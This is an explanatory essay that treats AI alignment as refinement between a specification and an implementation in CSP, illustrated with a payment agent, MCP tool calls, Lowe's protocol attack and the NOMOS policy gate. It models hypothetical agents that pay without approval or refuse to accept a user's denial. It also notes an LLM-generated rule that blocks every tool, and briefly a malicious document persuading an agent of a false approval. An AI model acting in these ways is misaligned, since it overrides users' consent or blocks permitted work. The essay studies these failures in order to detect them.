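# Refinement between specification and implementation as a definition of AI alignment

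## What does it mean for a system to refine its specification?

Refinement is a relation between two descriptions of a system. The specification describes everything the system may do; the implementation describes everything the built system can do. The implementation refines the specification when each of its possible behaviours is also a permitted one. Computer scientists worked the relation out for systems whose parts run at the same time and exchange messages, such as communication protocols and control systems. It also suggests a definition for artificial intelligence: an AI system is aligned with a specification when its possible behaviours form a subset of the permitted ones, or in symbols

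behaviours(IMPL) ⊆ behaviours(SPEC)

where IMPL stands for the implementation and SPEC for the specification.

The definition covers every possible run of a system, while a test shows only what the system did when somebody ran it. Roscoe (1997), in *The Theory and Practice of Concurrency*, calls a system nondeterministic when two copies of it may behave differently on identical inputs. He regards such systems as untestable in principle, because however often one behaves well in development, nobody can be sure that it will do so in the field. A language model that picks its words by random sampling is nondeterministic in this sense. Showing that it stays inside the permitted set requires an argument about all its possible behaviours, and that argument needs an exact description of both those behaviours and the permitted ones.

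People who call a system aligned may mean that it obeys its specification, or that the specification expresses what people want. Refinement concerns only whether the system obeys its specification. Suppose a company lets a software agent pay any invoice that an employee approves, and an employee approves a forged one. The agent follows its specification by paying the invoice, even though nobody at the company wanted the money to go. If the agent pays an overdue electricity bill without approval, it breaks the specification, but its owner may be delighted.

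Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, divide alignment into a normative problem, how AI systems should act, and a technical problem, how to make them comply. The essay *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* reaches the same division from formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that programs meet their specifications. A proof helps only if it proves the right theorem, and a complete proof of the wrong one can leave people worse off by making them feel safe. A companion essay, *AI alignment at which abstraction level*, links the choice of specification to what alignment researchers call value identification, and treats the complexity of human values as an obstacle to specifying them formally. The forum post *When is misalignment just a bug* separates specification bugs from implementation bugs. Its example of an implementation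 bug is a medical AI that misses a rare disease absent from its training, which the post does not count as misalignment. The phrase "aligned with a specification" avoids some of the ambiguity of "aligned" because it identifies the standard being met without implying that the standard is good.

### Events, processes and choices

Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a theory of programs that interact, supplies the exact descriptions. C.A.R. Hoare introduced the name in 1978 for a programming language in which each process kept its own variables and communicated with the others only through messages. Today's CSP is a second design with the same name. *A Theory of Communicating Sequential Processes* (Brookes, Hoare and Roscoe, 1984) gave it a mathematical basis by defining a process by what an outside observer could find out about it, and Hoare's textbook followed a year later. For a long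 time people reasoned in CSP by hand, which, as Roscoe notes, favoured small, elegant examples over practical ones. That changed in the 1990s with FDR (Failures/Divergences Refinement), a program that checks refinement automatically. Gavin Lowe used it to find a previously unknown attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which two computers use to establish each other's identity.

CSP describes a system only from the outside. Its smallest unit is the event, an action at the system's boundary. For example, *pay* is the moment at which a payment tool accepts an order. An event takes no time and happens only when every participant is ready. If the duration of a bank transfer mattered, Brookes and colleagues would represent it as two events, its start and its finish.

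The alphabet is the set of events that a model can describe, for example {*request*, *approve*, *deny*, *pay*, *report*}. A model with this alphabet can't express a limit on the size of a payment, because *pay* carries no amount. That would require separate events such as *pay.50* and *pay.100*. Roscoe thinks the choice of alphabet may be the most important decision in modelling a real system, and his cash machine example shows why. In his first model, entering the PIN is a single event that happens only when the number is right. This keeps the model short, but if a customer has forgotten the PIN, the machine gets stuck with the card inside. A better model needs separate events for entry, acceptance and rejection.

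A process describes which events can happen and in what order. The simplest process is STOP, which does nothing. Prefixing puts an event in front of a process, so `pay → STOP` makes one payment and then does nothing. A definition may also refer to itself, so `PAYER = pay → report → PAYER` alternates payments and reports forever.

CSP has two kinds of choice, and the difference matters for agents. In an external choice, written □, the environment decides, so `approve → STOP □ deny → STOP` accepts whichever event the user supplies. In an internal choice, written ⊓, the process decides and the environment cannot influence it. `approve → STOP ⊓ deny → STOP` may therefore refuse a user who will only approve or one who will only deny, and only a user ready for either event is sure of getting one.

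The symbol □ does not always let the user choose the branch. In `approve → pay → STOP □ approve → report → STOP`, both branches start with the same event, so after the user approves, the process may take either one. A choice written with ⊓ need not be random. Roscoe models a cash machine's refusal of a withdrawal as an internal choice because the customer cannot see the cash level, the network or all the account information available to the bank's computers. The machine may be following fixed rules, but a model that leaves out the causes of its decision has to allow either outcome.

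Parallel composition, written `‖`, runs two processes together and synchronizes them on every event their alphabets share. For example, an agent `approve → pay → STOP` and a bank `pay → settle → STOP` share only *pay*, so together they behave as `approve → pay → settle → STOP`. Hiding, written `\`, turns chosen events into internal steps that happen by themselves and that an observer can't see. To an observer, `(approve → pay → settle → STOP) \ {settle}` is the same as `approve → pay → STOP`.

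### How an agent reaches its tools

AI developers use "agent" to mean a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools. Many agents reach their tools through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month in July 2026, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026).

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the standard's three roles. The host is the application the user sees; it coordinates the language model, holds the full conversation and handles consent. The host contains clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server. A server offers tools, such as a database query or a payment, and receives only the part of the conversation it needs.

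To start a tool call, the client sends `tools/list`, and the server returns each tool's name, description and inputs. The model selects a tool, and the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The server returns a result, which the client passes to the model, and the model may then call another tool or answer the user. If the server needs confirmation partway through, it returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer attached.

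The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and the protocol prescribes no particular way for users and models to interact. Asking the user to approve a payment is therefore left to the host. A host could exchange only valid MCP messages and never ask for approval, so conformity to the protocol is a much weaker property than conformity to a rule about approving payments.

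The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions and the opening handshake between client and server (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Previously, a server could keep a session, a memory of the connection that later requests relied on. In production, this could mean routing a client to the same machine each time and maintaining a shared store of sessions, according to a preview of the release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Now every request carries its own protocol version and list of capabilities, and any machine can answer it. A server that needs memory across calls returns an explicit handle, such as a shopping basket's identifier, which the language model must pass back as an argument in the next call.

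The change matters to anyone writing a specification, because a payment server can no longer rely on the connection itself to establish that an approval came before the call. Either the host has to keep track of the order, or the request has to carry evidence of it. A handle alone is weak evidence, because the Model Context Protocol treats it as a name and advises servers that authenticate their callers to check the caller's authorisation on every call.

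Over HTTP, the new version also requires a client to resend a request under a new number if the connection breaks before the answer arrives. If the bank had already moved the money, the repeat may move it again. Whether the model shows this depends on what *pay* means in its alphabet. If *pay* stands for each order the server carries out, the model contains two *pay* events, and a rule can forbid the second. If it stands for each payment the user asked for, the model contains only one event, and the mistake doesn't appear.

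### A payment agent and its specification

Take an agent that makes payments for a user and must ask before each one. Its specification is

SPEC = request → (approve → pay → report → SPEC □ deny → report → SPEC)

The agent asks for permission to make a payment (*request*), and the user chooses *approve* or *deny*. After *approve*, the agent pays and reports; after *deny*, it reports without paying. It then returns to the start and may ask again. The choice is external, so the agent cannot make it for the user. Four of the five events pass between the user and the host, and only *pay* goes to a tool server, as a `tools/call`. SPEC does not constrain the amount, the payee or the truth of the report, so an agent could conform to it and still send the money to the wrong person.

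Now the implementation. Let HOST stand for the application together with the language model inside it, and let SERVER stand for the payment server, which takes an order and returns a result:

HOST = request → (approve → pay → result → report → HOST □ deny → report → HOST)

SERVER = pay → result → SERVER

IMPL = (HOST ‖ SERVER) \\ {result}

The two components share *pay* and *result*, so neither event can happen unless both are ready for it. The server waits at *pay* until the host has an approval. When the user denies the payment, the host goes straight to *report* and the server never moves. Hiding *result* removes the one event that SPEC does not mention, and what remains is, event for event, SPEC. This IMPL therefore refines SPEC in the most comfortable way, by being equal to it. (Whether a real language model behaves like HOST is a separate matter, on which the algebra has no bearing.)

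SPEC and IMPL are both processes in the same notation. As *Refinement overview* (2016) points out, this sets CSP apart from most formal methods, which have one language for the system and another for the properties it should have. People can write properties separately in CSP too. One might require that in every sequence of events the number of payments never exceeds the number of approvals:

(number of *pay*) ≤ (number of *approve*)

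Roscoe shows that the two are equivalent. If some process can satisfy a rule of this type, then there is a most permissive process that satisfies it, and a system obeys the rule exactly when that process can also perform every sequence the system can. SPEC satisfies the rule about payments but is stricter, since it also requires a request before each approval and a report after each payment.

With both sides in one language, refinement has a compact definition. CSP writes SPEC ⊑ IMPL for "IMPL refines SPEC", and this holds when

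SPEC ⊓ IMPL = SPEC

IMPL refines SPEC if an observer could never tell a process that behaves like SPEC from one that may behave like either SPEC or IMPL. This means SPEC already permits everything IMPL can do. An implementation can do less than its specification permits, because it may settle choices that the specification left to the builder.

Two properties of the relation make it useful to engineers. It is transitive, so a designer can move from specification to finished system through a chain of intermediate designs,

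SPEC ⊑ P₁ ⊑ … ⊑ Pₙ ⊑ IMPL

and check only one link at a time. This practice goes by the name of stepwise refinement. The relation also survives substitution. If the company replaces SERVER with a new payment server that refines it, the whole system still refines SPEC, and nobody has to go back and examine the host. For systems that agents assemble out of other people's tool servers this is an attractive property, though it holds only if somebody has a specification for each server and has checked the server against it.

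*Refinement overview* describes how FDR and similar programs check refinement by search. The program turns each process into a diagram of states joined by arrows, with an event on each visible arrow, and converts SPEC's diagram into a normal form. It then searches both diagrams together for something that IMPL can do and SPEC cannot. Suppose a faulty host pays even after a denial. After *request* and *deny*, SPEC allows only *report*, but IMPL can perform *pay*. The check fails, and the program prints the sequence ⟨*request*, *deny*, *pay*⟩, which usually helps an engineer more than knowing only that the check failed.

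The method must visit every state. SPEC has only four: waiting for a request, waiting for the user's decision, about to pay, and about to report. A version that kept a running total of all money spent would have infinitely many, and the search would never finish. Roscoe's remedy is to restrict such a number to the range needed for the particular case.

The formula at the start did not define "behaviour", for which CSP has three main definitions. Trace refinement compares the sequences of events that the two processes can perform, so it detects forbidden actions. Failures refinement also compares the events that they can refuse, so it detects deadlock too. Failures-divergences refinement adds a comparison of endless internal activity. A system can pass trace refinement but fail the other two.

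## Is it enough that the system never performs a forbidden action?

Trace refinement is the simplest of CSP's three relations. A trace is a finite sequence of visible events that a process can perform, such as ⟨*request*, *approve*, *pay*⟩, and traces(P) is the set of all traces of a process P. IMPL trace-refines SPEC when

traces(IMPL) ⊆ traces(SPEC)

so that anything an observer could write down while watching IMPL is something SPEC could also have produced. A few rules give the traces of a process from its definition:

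traces(STOP) = {⟨⟩}

traces(a → P) = {⟨⟩} ∪ {⟨a⟩⌢s : s ∈ traces(P)}

traces(P □ Q) = traces(P ⊓ Q) = traces(P) ∪ traces(Q)

Here ⟨⟩ is the empty trace and ⌢ joins two sequences. Hiding deletes the hidden events from every trace. External and internal choice have the same traces, because a list of events doesn't record who chose them. An observer may stop writing at any moment, so every prefix of a trace in traces(P) is also in traces(P).

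The traces of the payment specification with at most three events are ⟨⟩, ⟨*request*⟩, ⟨*request*, *approve*⟩, ⟨*request*, *deny*⟩, ⟨*request*, *approve*, *pay*⟩ and ⟨*request*, *deny*, *report*⟩. Now replace the correct host with one that sometimes forgets to ask:

HASTY = request → (ASK ⊓ pay → result → report → HASTY)

ASK = approve → pay → result → report → HASTY □ deny → report → HASTY

The choice between asking first and paying immediately is internal, because the user does not control which one the language model does. This host, combined with the same payment server as before and with *result* hidden, can perform ⟨*request*, *pay*⟩. SPEC cannot, so trace refinement fails. It would fail even if the host skipped asking only once in a million requests, because traces do not include probabilities.

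### How a program checks trace refinement

SPEC repeats forever and so has infinitely many traces, which rules out comparing the two sets one trace at a time. FDR compares states instead. Its search needs SPEC in normal form because a specification can be in several different states after the same trace. Suppose somebody writes the payment rule as

SPLIT = request → approve → pay → report → SPLIT □ request → deny → report → SPLIT

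SPLIT has exactly the same traces as SPEC, but after *request* it has already taken one of its branches and will accept only *approve* or only *deny*. A program that compared the correct host with the approve-only state would wrongly report a violation when the host accepted *deny*. FS(E)L's *Checking refinement*, part of the manual for an earlier version of FDR, gives this problem as the reason for the normal form, which is a deterministic automaton, meaning a diagram of states with no internal steps and at most one arrow for each event out of any state.

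The conversion is called subset construction. Each state of the new automaton is the set of all old states that the specification could be in after a given trace. After *request*, SPLIT's new automaton is in the set containing both the approve-only and the deny-only state, so it permits either event. SPEC is already deterministic, so its four states stay as they are.

The program then explores pairs of states, one from the specification and one from the implementation. At each pair it checks that the specification permits every visible event the implementation can perform next. If so, it adds the pairs that follow. A visible event moves both sides forward, while an internal step moves only the implementation. For the hasty host, the search goes like this:

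| Pair | SPEC is waiting for | IMPL is | IMPL can do next | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *request* | at the start | *request* | passes |
| 2 | *approve* or *deny* | choosing whether to ask | an internal step | passes |
| 3 | *approve* or *deny* | waiting for the user | *approve* or *deny* | passes |
| 4 | *approve* or *deny* | about to pay unasked | *pay* | fails |

The program stores each pair along with the pair it came from. Going back from pair 4, it recovers *request* and one internal step, and adding the forbidden event gives the trace ⟨*request*, *pay*⟩. Cocotec's *Refinement Checking*, from the manual for the current version of FDR, explains that the search is breadth first, checking all pairs one step from the start, then all pairs two steps away, and so on. The violation it finds is therefore always a shortest one, counting internal steps as well as visible events. IMPL may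 have another violation with fewer visible events but more internal steps.

With the correct host, the program finds only five pairs. Four match the four states of SPEC. The fifth arises because the host waits for the hidden *result* while SPEC is already waiting for *report*. After *report*, both sides return to the starting pair, which the program has already checked, so the search ends. Checking these five pairs therefore covers runs of any length.

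*Correct and Efficient Antichain Algorithms for Refinement Checking* (Laveaux, Groote and Willemse, 2019) proves that the method is sound and complete. In its version, the deterministic automaton also contains the empty set ∅, which it enters after any trace that the specification cannot perform. Each trace leads the automaton to exactly one set. So if IMPL can reach a state I by a forbidden trace, the search reaches the pair (∅, I), and any trace that leads the search to such a pair is forbidden. Trace refinement therefore fails if and only if the search can reach a pair containing ∅.

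### What the check costs

Subset construction can produce an automaton exponentially larger than the specification, since a specification with *n* states has 2ⁿ sets of states. Suppose every payment is either *large* or *small*, and the rule permits *audit* only when the tenth most recent payment was large. A nondeterministic specification can express this with 11 states. At any large payment it may branch off, count nine more payments and then allow *audit*. A deterministic automaton has to track which of the last ten payments were large, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If the rule depended on the thirtieth most recent payment instead, the automaton would need more than a billion.

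No algorithm is likely to remove this problem entirely. Laveaux and colleagues note that deciding refinement is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-hard problem. But PSPACE-hardness describes the worst case. According to FS(E)L, the deterministic automaton is usually smaller than the original specification, and often much smaller. People tend to write specifications that other people can follow, and those rarely branch in the way the audit rule does.

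The implementation needs no such conversion, but it is often the larger of the two. When components run in parallel, their state counts multiply, so ten tool servers with ten states each can have up to ten billion combined states. The number of pairs is at most the number of states in the specification's automaton times the number in the implementation.

Laveaux and colleagues reduce the work by skipping some pairs. Once the search has covered a pair (U, I), it can ignore any pair (V, I) in which V contains all of U, because U forbids every trace that V forbids. They found that an earlier algorithm of this type handled trace refinement correctly but gave wrong answers for failures-divergences refinement, even though its designers had published a proof. Trusting a machine-checked result therefore also requires trusting the checker.

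Even with infinitely many pairs, a breadth-first search will eventually find any violation that exists, provided each state has only finitely many next steps, because a violating trace is finite. But if there is no violation, the search never finishes, so it can't establish that there is none. A better search wouldn't solve this in general, because processes with unlimited memory can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide such questions for all programs.

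Roscoe's remedy, limiting the range, makes the model smaller than the system. *Verifying Correctness of Shared Channels in a Cooperatively Scheduled Process-Oriented Language* (Pedersen and Chalmers, 2025) uses FDR to check part of the software that runs programs written in ProcessJ. FDR cannot handle an unbounded queue, so the model caps the length of its queue of waiting processes at the number of processes, although the real software sets no limit. A cap like this is harmless if the system could never exceed it. Otherwise the check covers only the runs that stay within the cap, and the rest need a separate argument.

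### Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol

The best-known success of trace checking includes such an argument. It concerns a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. Two computers, here called Alice and Bob, run the protocol using public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with Bob's public key but only Bob can open it. As Paulson (2022) explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, people who verify such protocols assume that the encryption itself is perfect and look for attacks that get around it.

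Leaving out the steps that fetch the keys, the protocol has three messages. NA and NB are nonces, random numbers that Alice and Bob generate for a single run:

- Alice to Bob: NA and Alice's name, locked with Bob's key
- Bob to Alice: NA and NB, locked with Alice's key
- Alice to Bob: NB, locked with Bob's key

Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so whoever sends back NA should be Bob. By the same reasoning, whoever sends back NB should be Alice.

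In 1996 Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, modelled Alice, Bob and an intruder as CSP processes. The intruder can overhear and intercept any message, open those locked with its own key, send new messages containing any nonce it has learned, and replay messages it cannot read. It is also an ordinary user of the network, so Alice may choose to talk to it. Lowe then wrote specifications of the same form as "no payment without approval". One of them, in simplified notation, is

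RULE = alice_starts_with_bob → bob_accepts_alice → RULE

with every other event free to happen at any time. Bob may accept a session with Alice only if Alice has started one with him.

FDR confirmed the corresponding rule for Alice, but found that the system does not trace-refine the rule for Bob. The violating trace has eight events before Bob's mistaken acceptance, and amounts to this attack:

1. Alice starts a session with the intruder, sending NA and her name locked with the intruder's key.
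2. The intruder opens the message, locks its contents with Bob's key and sends it to Bob as if it came from Alice.
3. Bob replies with NA and NB, locked with Alice's key. The intruder can't open this, but passes it on to Alice.
4. Alice sees NA, takes the message for the intruder's own reply, and returns NB locked with the intruder's key.
5. The intruder now has NB and sends it to Bob, who accepts a session with "Alice".

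Every message in this attack has the form that its recipient expects. The protocol had been in the literature for 17 years before anyone broke it, and during that time somebody had even published an incorrect proof of it. (An earlier paper had already reported the attack by itself; the 1996 paper shows how a refinement checker finds it.)

The repair is to add Bob's name to his reply. Alice, who expects a reply from the intruder, then sees the wrong name and stops. FDR found no attack on the corrected protocol, but it searched a system with only one Alice and one Bob, each with a single nonce. Lowe then proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on this small one. He regards that proof as considerably simpler than a direct proof for systems of every size, because FDR had already checked the small case.

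The result also depended on how Lowe modelled the intruder. The attack begins when Alice willingly opens a session with the intruder, so the search could not have produced this trace if Lowe had modelled the intruder only as an outsider with whom no honest user would talk.

### Why traces capture safety properties

Rules like "no payment without approval" and "no acceptance unless Alice has started a session" belong to a class that computer scientists call safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, make this precise by treating a property P as a set of infinite executions. P is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P, some finite beginning σᵢ already settles the matter:

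σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

Whatever continuation β follows, the execution stays outside P. Once the agent has paid without approval, the rule is broken for good, even if the user approves a minute later or the payee sends the money back. (The bad event also has a definite moment, which is why a program watching the agent could in principle block it.)

Trace refinement preserves every safety property, because if IMPL violates one, some finite trace of IMPL shows the violation. That trace also belongs to SPEC, so SPEC violates the property as well. The converse also holds. If SPEC cannot perform a trace *t*, then "the system never performs *t*" is a safety property of SPEC. If IMPL has all of SPEC's safety properties, it has this one, so it cannot perform *t* either. So IMPL trace-refines SPEC exactly when it has all of SPEC's safety properties. Van Glabbeek (2010), in *The Coarsest Precongruences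 Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties*, proves the stronger result that inclusion of finite traces is the least demanding relation that preserves safety properties and still holds when the processes run inside larger systems.

"The agent eventually makes every payment that the user approves" is a different type of rule, called a liveness property. No finite trace can violate it, because the agent might still pay after any delay. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Pay, but only after approval" combines a ban on paying before approval with a requirement to pay at some point. Trace refinement can enforce the ban but not the requirement to pay.

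### What traces cannot require

The only trace of STOP is ⟨⟩, which is also a trace of every other process, so STOP trace-refines every specification. If alignment means trace refinement, then a payment agent that crashes on startup is aligned with SPEC. The software newsletter Computer Things makes the corresponding point about safety properties, and adds that liveness properties are much less common but often core business requirements.

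An agent can also stop halfway. The process `request → approve → pay → STOP` takes the user's money and never reports, yet all of its traces belong to SPEC. Under trace refinement, SPEC only forbids the agent from doing anything else after a payment until it reports, even though SPEC seems to require the report itself.

More worrying for the user is an agent that never accepts a refusal:

YES = request → approve → pay → report → YES

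YES never pays without approval, so it passes. But a user who wants to deny the payment can only leave the request unanswered. The approval step exists so that the user can refuse, and trace refinement does not guarantee that they can.

Requiring IMPL and SPEC to have exactly the same traces is not enough to repair the definition. It excludes both STOP and YES, since neither can perform ⟨*request*, *deny*⟩, but it also rejects an agent that its builders deliberately limited to one payment, even though the definition is supposed to let an implementation do less than its specification permits. It also still admits agents that may fail to respond. Pedersen and Chalmers give the example of a process that may either follow its specification or stop immediately. For the payment agent this is SPEC ⊓ STOP, which has exactly the traces of SPEC but may never respond to anyone. An agent that decides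 for itself, after each request, whether to accept only *approve* or only *deny* also has the same traces as SPEC.

Adding a deadline doesn't rule out STOP either. Suppose the alphabet gains an event *tick* for every hour that passes, and SPEC allows at most 24 ticks between *approve* and *pay*. The trace check now catches an agent that waits 25 hours. But STOP still passes, because the traces model doesn't require a process to perform *tick*, and STOP's only trace is ⟨⟩.

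In TLA+, another language for specifying systems, a specification can explicitly require progress. Each specification is a logical formula about a whole sequence of states, and IMPL refines SPEC when IMPL's formula implies SPEC's. Refinement therefore preserves liveness as well as safety, but someone still has to write the liveness condition into the specification. Wayne's *Specification Refinement* gives the example of two threads that each add one to a counter. If reading the counter and writing it back are separate steps, both threads may read 0 and write 1, and the checker reports that this design does not refine one in which each addition is a single step. The single-step specification has no liveness condition, so a counter that never moved would refine it.

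A CSP trace cannot show deadlock because it contains only events. A process that has stopped for good leaves the same trace as one whose observer has stopped recording. To tell them apart, CSP also records which events a process can refuse. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock as a safety property because they observe a program's states, including deadlocked ones.

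## How can a specification rule out deadlock?

A specification can rule out deadlock if it records what a process may refuse as well as what it may do. Suppose an observer offers a process a set of events X and waits. If the process has no internal step left to take and cannot perform any event in X, it refuses X. A failure is a pair (s, X), meaning that the process can perform the trace s and then refuse X. With Σ for the whole alphabet, here {*request*, *approve*, *deny*, *pay*, *report*}, the basic rules are

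failures(STOP) = {(⟨⟩, X) : X ⊆ Σ}

failures(a → P) = {(⟨⟩, X) : a ∉ X} ∪ {(⟨a⟩⌢s, X) : (s, X) ∈ failures(P)}

STOP refuses everything. The process a → P at first refuses any set that leaves out a, and after a it refuses whatever P refuses. IMPL failures-refines SPEC when

traces(IMPL) ⊆ traces(SPEC) and failures(IMPL) ⊆ failures(SPEC)

The condition on traces is still necessary. A process that performs *pay* and then takes internal steps forever never settles into a state in which it can refuse anything, so none of its failures has a trace that includes *pay*.

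At the start, the payment specification can refuse any set without *request*. After ⟨*request*⟩ it can refuse only sets that contain neither *approve* nor *deny*. All the agents in this table trace-refine SPEC, but each has a failure that SPEC lacks:

| Agent | Failure that SPEC lacks |
|---|---|
| STOP, which never starts | (⟨⟩, {*request*}) |
| SPEC ⊓ STOP, which may never start | (⟨⟩, {*request*}) |
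| YES, which cannot take no for an answer | (⟨*request*⟩, {*deny*}) |
| SPLIT, which accepts only one of the two answers | (⟨*request*⟩, {*deny*}) |
| `request → approve → pay → STOP` | (⟨*request*, *approve*, *pay*⟩, {*report*}) |

So "the user can always say no", which no set of permitted traces could express, is now part of what SPEC requires.

Failures also distinguish the two kinds of choice. P ⊓ Q has every failure of P and every failure of Q, because the process may become either one. P □ Q can initially refuse a set only if both P and Q can refuse it. For example, `(approve → STOP) ⊓ (deny → STOP)` can initially refuse {*approve*} or {*deny*}, but not {*approve*, *deny*}. If □ replaces ⊓, the process can initially refuse none of these sets. The version with □ therefore refines the version with ⊓, but not the reverse.

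A refusal has to be a set of events for the same reason. The process `STOP ⊓ (approve → STOP □ deny → STOP)` can also refuse *approve* and *deny* individually, but it can refuse both at once, which leaves a user who would accept either outcome with neither event available.

A refinement checker needs only one addition to its search through pairs of states. Wherever the implementation has no internal step available, the checker compares the events the implementation offers with those the specification requires it to offer. It skips states where an internal step is available. The correct payment system passes through such a state when the host is waiting for the hidden *result* while SPEC is already waiting for *report*. The system does not offer *report* at that moment, but it does after the next internal step, so this is not a violation.

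### Deadlock freedom as a refinement

A process deadlocks after s if it has the failure (s, Σ), a refusal of every event there is. To test for this, CSP uses the most permissive process that never does it:

DF = ⊓ {e → DF : e ∈ Σ}

At each step DF itself picks one event and refuses all the others. It can pick any event, so after any trace it can refuse any subset of Σ except Σ itself. Its traces are all the sequences over Σ, so every process P meets the trace condition, and P refines DF exactly when P has no failure (s, Σ).

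The check finds errors that testing is likely to miss. Pedersen and Chalmers recall a small program, written for an imaginary Mars rover, that could deadlock. Its designers calculated that it would have to run for about 8 million seconds, over 90 days, to have an even chance of deadlocking. FDR found the deadlock immediately and printed a trace leading to it.

DF is a weak specification, though. YES refines it, since YES by itself always has a next event. The trouble starts when YES meets a user who only ever denies:

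NO = request → deny → report → NO

Two processes running together refuse any shared event that either one refuses. After *request*, YES refuses everything except *approve*, and NO refuses *approve*, so the two deadlock together. Finding this deadlock requires checking the agent and the user together. Failures refinement makes the check reusable, because if SPEC cannot deadlock with a certain user, no agent that failures-refines SPEC can deadlock with that user either.

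Successful termination needs separate treatment, because a process that has finished its work also performs no further events. CSP distinguishes STOP from SKIP, a process that does nothing except terminate, and marks termination with a special event ✓. An agent that handles one payment and ends in SKIP would fail the check against DF, which never terminates. The specification that allows for finishing is

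DF✓ = SKIP ⊓ (⊓ {e → DF✓ : e ∈ Σ})

A process refines DF✓ if, before it terminates, it never refuses ✓ and every event in Σ at the same time. The one-payment agent refines DF✓ if it ends in SKIP, but not if it ends in STOP.

It still does not refine SPEC, which requires the agent to accept another *request* after each report. Replacing the return to SPEC with an internal choice between returning and SKIP fixes this. Under failures refinement, then, an implementation may do less than its specification permits only where the author has written that option into the specification.

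A deadlock can also occur when only one component terminates. In CSP, a parallel system terminates only once all its components have. If the host finishes while the payment server keeps waiting for the next *pay*, neither ✓ nor any other event can happen. A modeller who regards this as a proper ending can add a shared event *close*, after which both components terminate.

### A circular wait between client and server

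Before July 2026, a server using the Model Context Protocol could send the client a request of its own in the middle of a tool call. It might ask the client's language model to write something, a feature called sampling, or ask the user for information. Let *call* and *result* begin and end the tool call, let *ask* be the moment when the client takes up the server's question, and let *answer* be the moment when the server receives the reply. A careless client and a server that always asks are

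CLIENT = call → result → CLIENT

SERVER = call → ask → answer → result → SERVER

After ⟨*call*⟩, CLIENT accepts only *result* and so refuses {*call*, *ask*, *answer*}. SERVER accepts only *ask* and refuses {*call*, *answer*, *result*}. Together they refuse all four events. The client is waiting for the result, and the server cannot produce it until the client answers. A trace check would find nothing wrong, because the only traces are ⟨⟩ and ⟨*call*⟩, and both are harmless. A client that can take questions while it waits removes the deadlock:

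CLIENT = call → WAITING

WAITING = result → CLIENT □ ask → answer → WAITING

This second client follows the published protocol's intended design. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024) describes calls to the language model as nested inside other server features, and the next year's version uses the same wording (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, a proposal to tighten the rule, describes nesting as the intended design for all server requests except *ping*, which only checks that the connection is alive.

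*Roots/List Request Hangs in Client-Server Communication*, by the developer mjunaidca, reports that a real system still hung with version 1.10.1 of the protocol's Python kit. A tool asked the client which directories it could work in, and both programs then waited indefinitely, with no error or timeout, although every network request in the log had succeeded. The client had a function ready to answer the question, so it was already the second, careful kind of client.

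The fault was in the connection. The server was running in stateless mode, so it kept no memory between HTTP requests. maxisbey (2026) explained in *fix: raise clear error for server-to-client requests in stateless mode* that the hang could happen in two ways. If the server was set to reply with a single message, the kit discarded the question before it left the server. If the server was set to stream its reply, the question reached the client, but the answer came back as a new HTTP request, and the part of the server that received it had no record of the question.

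A model with only CLIENT and SERVER would have passed the deadlock check. Finding this error requires a third process that models the connection and may refuse *ask* or *answer*. Pedersen and Chalmers similarly object that the usual way of verifying such systems leaves out the software that runs the processes and assumes that any event can happen as soon as both sides are ready. In their models of ProcessJ, the specification and implementation refined each other only when there were at least as many schedulers as processes.

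The repair, merged in January 2026, makes the server raise an error immediately. This removes the deadlock, but the system would still fail a specification that requires a result after every call, so the specification's author has to decide whether *error* is an acceptable ending. A month later, LucaButBoring (2026) fixed a hang in the TypeScript kit that affected the opposite case, server requests made outside any client call. These reports show that the old design could hang in practice, but not how often it did.

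The July 2026 version avoids the nested request by having the client repeat the call with the answer in a field named `inputResponses` (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the Ruby kit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, the new version deprecates sampling, but connections that use the 2025 version still fully support it, so the nested design remains available.

### Rules that block their own fulfilment

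Many developers put a gate between an agent and its tools. This program checks each proposed tool call against a set of rules. In CSP terms, the gate runs in parallel with the agent and shares every tool call with it. The gate therefore cannot add traces or make the system less safe in the sense of trace refinement, but every rule adds refusals.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, show how this goes wrong when a language model writes the rules. NOMOS is a compiler that turns a company's written policy into a gate in four passes. The first splits the document into clauses. The second is the only one that uses a language model, which proposes rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds", choosing conditions from a fixed list. NOMOS runs this pass five times and keeps the rules that a majority of the runs produce. The third pass checks these rules, and the fourth writes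 out those that remain. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and what the user typed. If a malicious document persuades the agent that the user has approved a transfer, the gate still has no record of that approval.

One retail policy required the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two identity lookup tools, which were the only tools that could authenticate anyone. The gated system therefore refuses all tool calls after the empty trace, and no later event can change that.

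The third pass catches the error with a set operation. For each condition, a table written by a person lists the tools that can satisfy it, and the compiler removes those tools from the ones that the rule blocks:

T := T ∖ Enable[condition]

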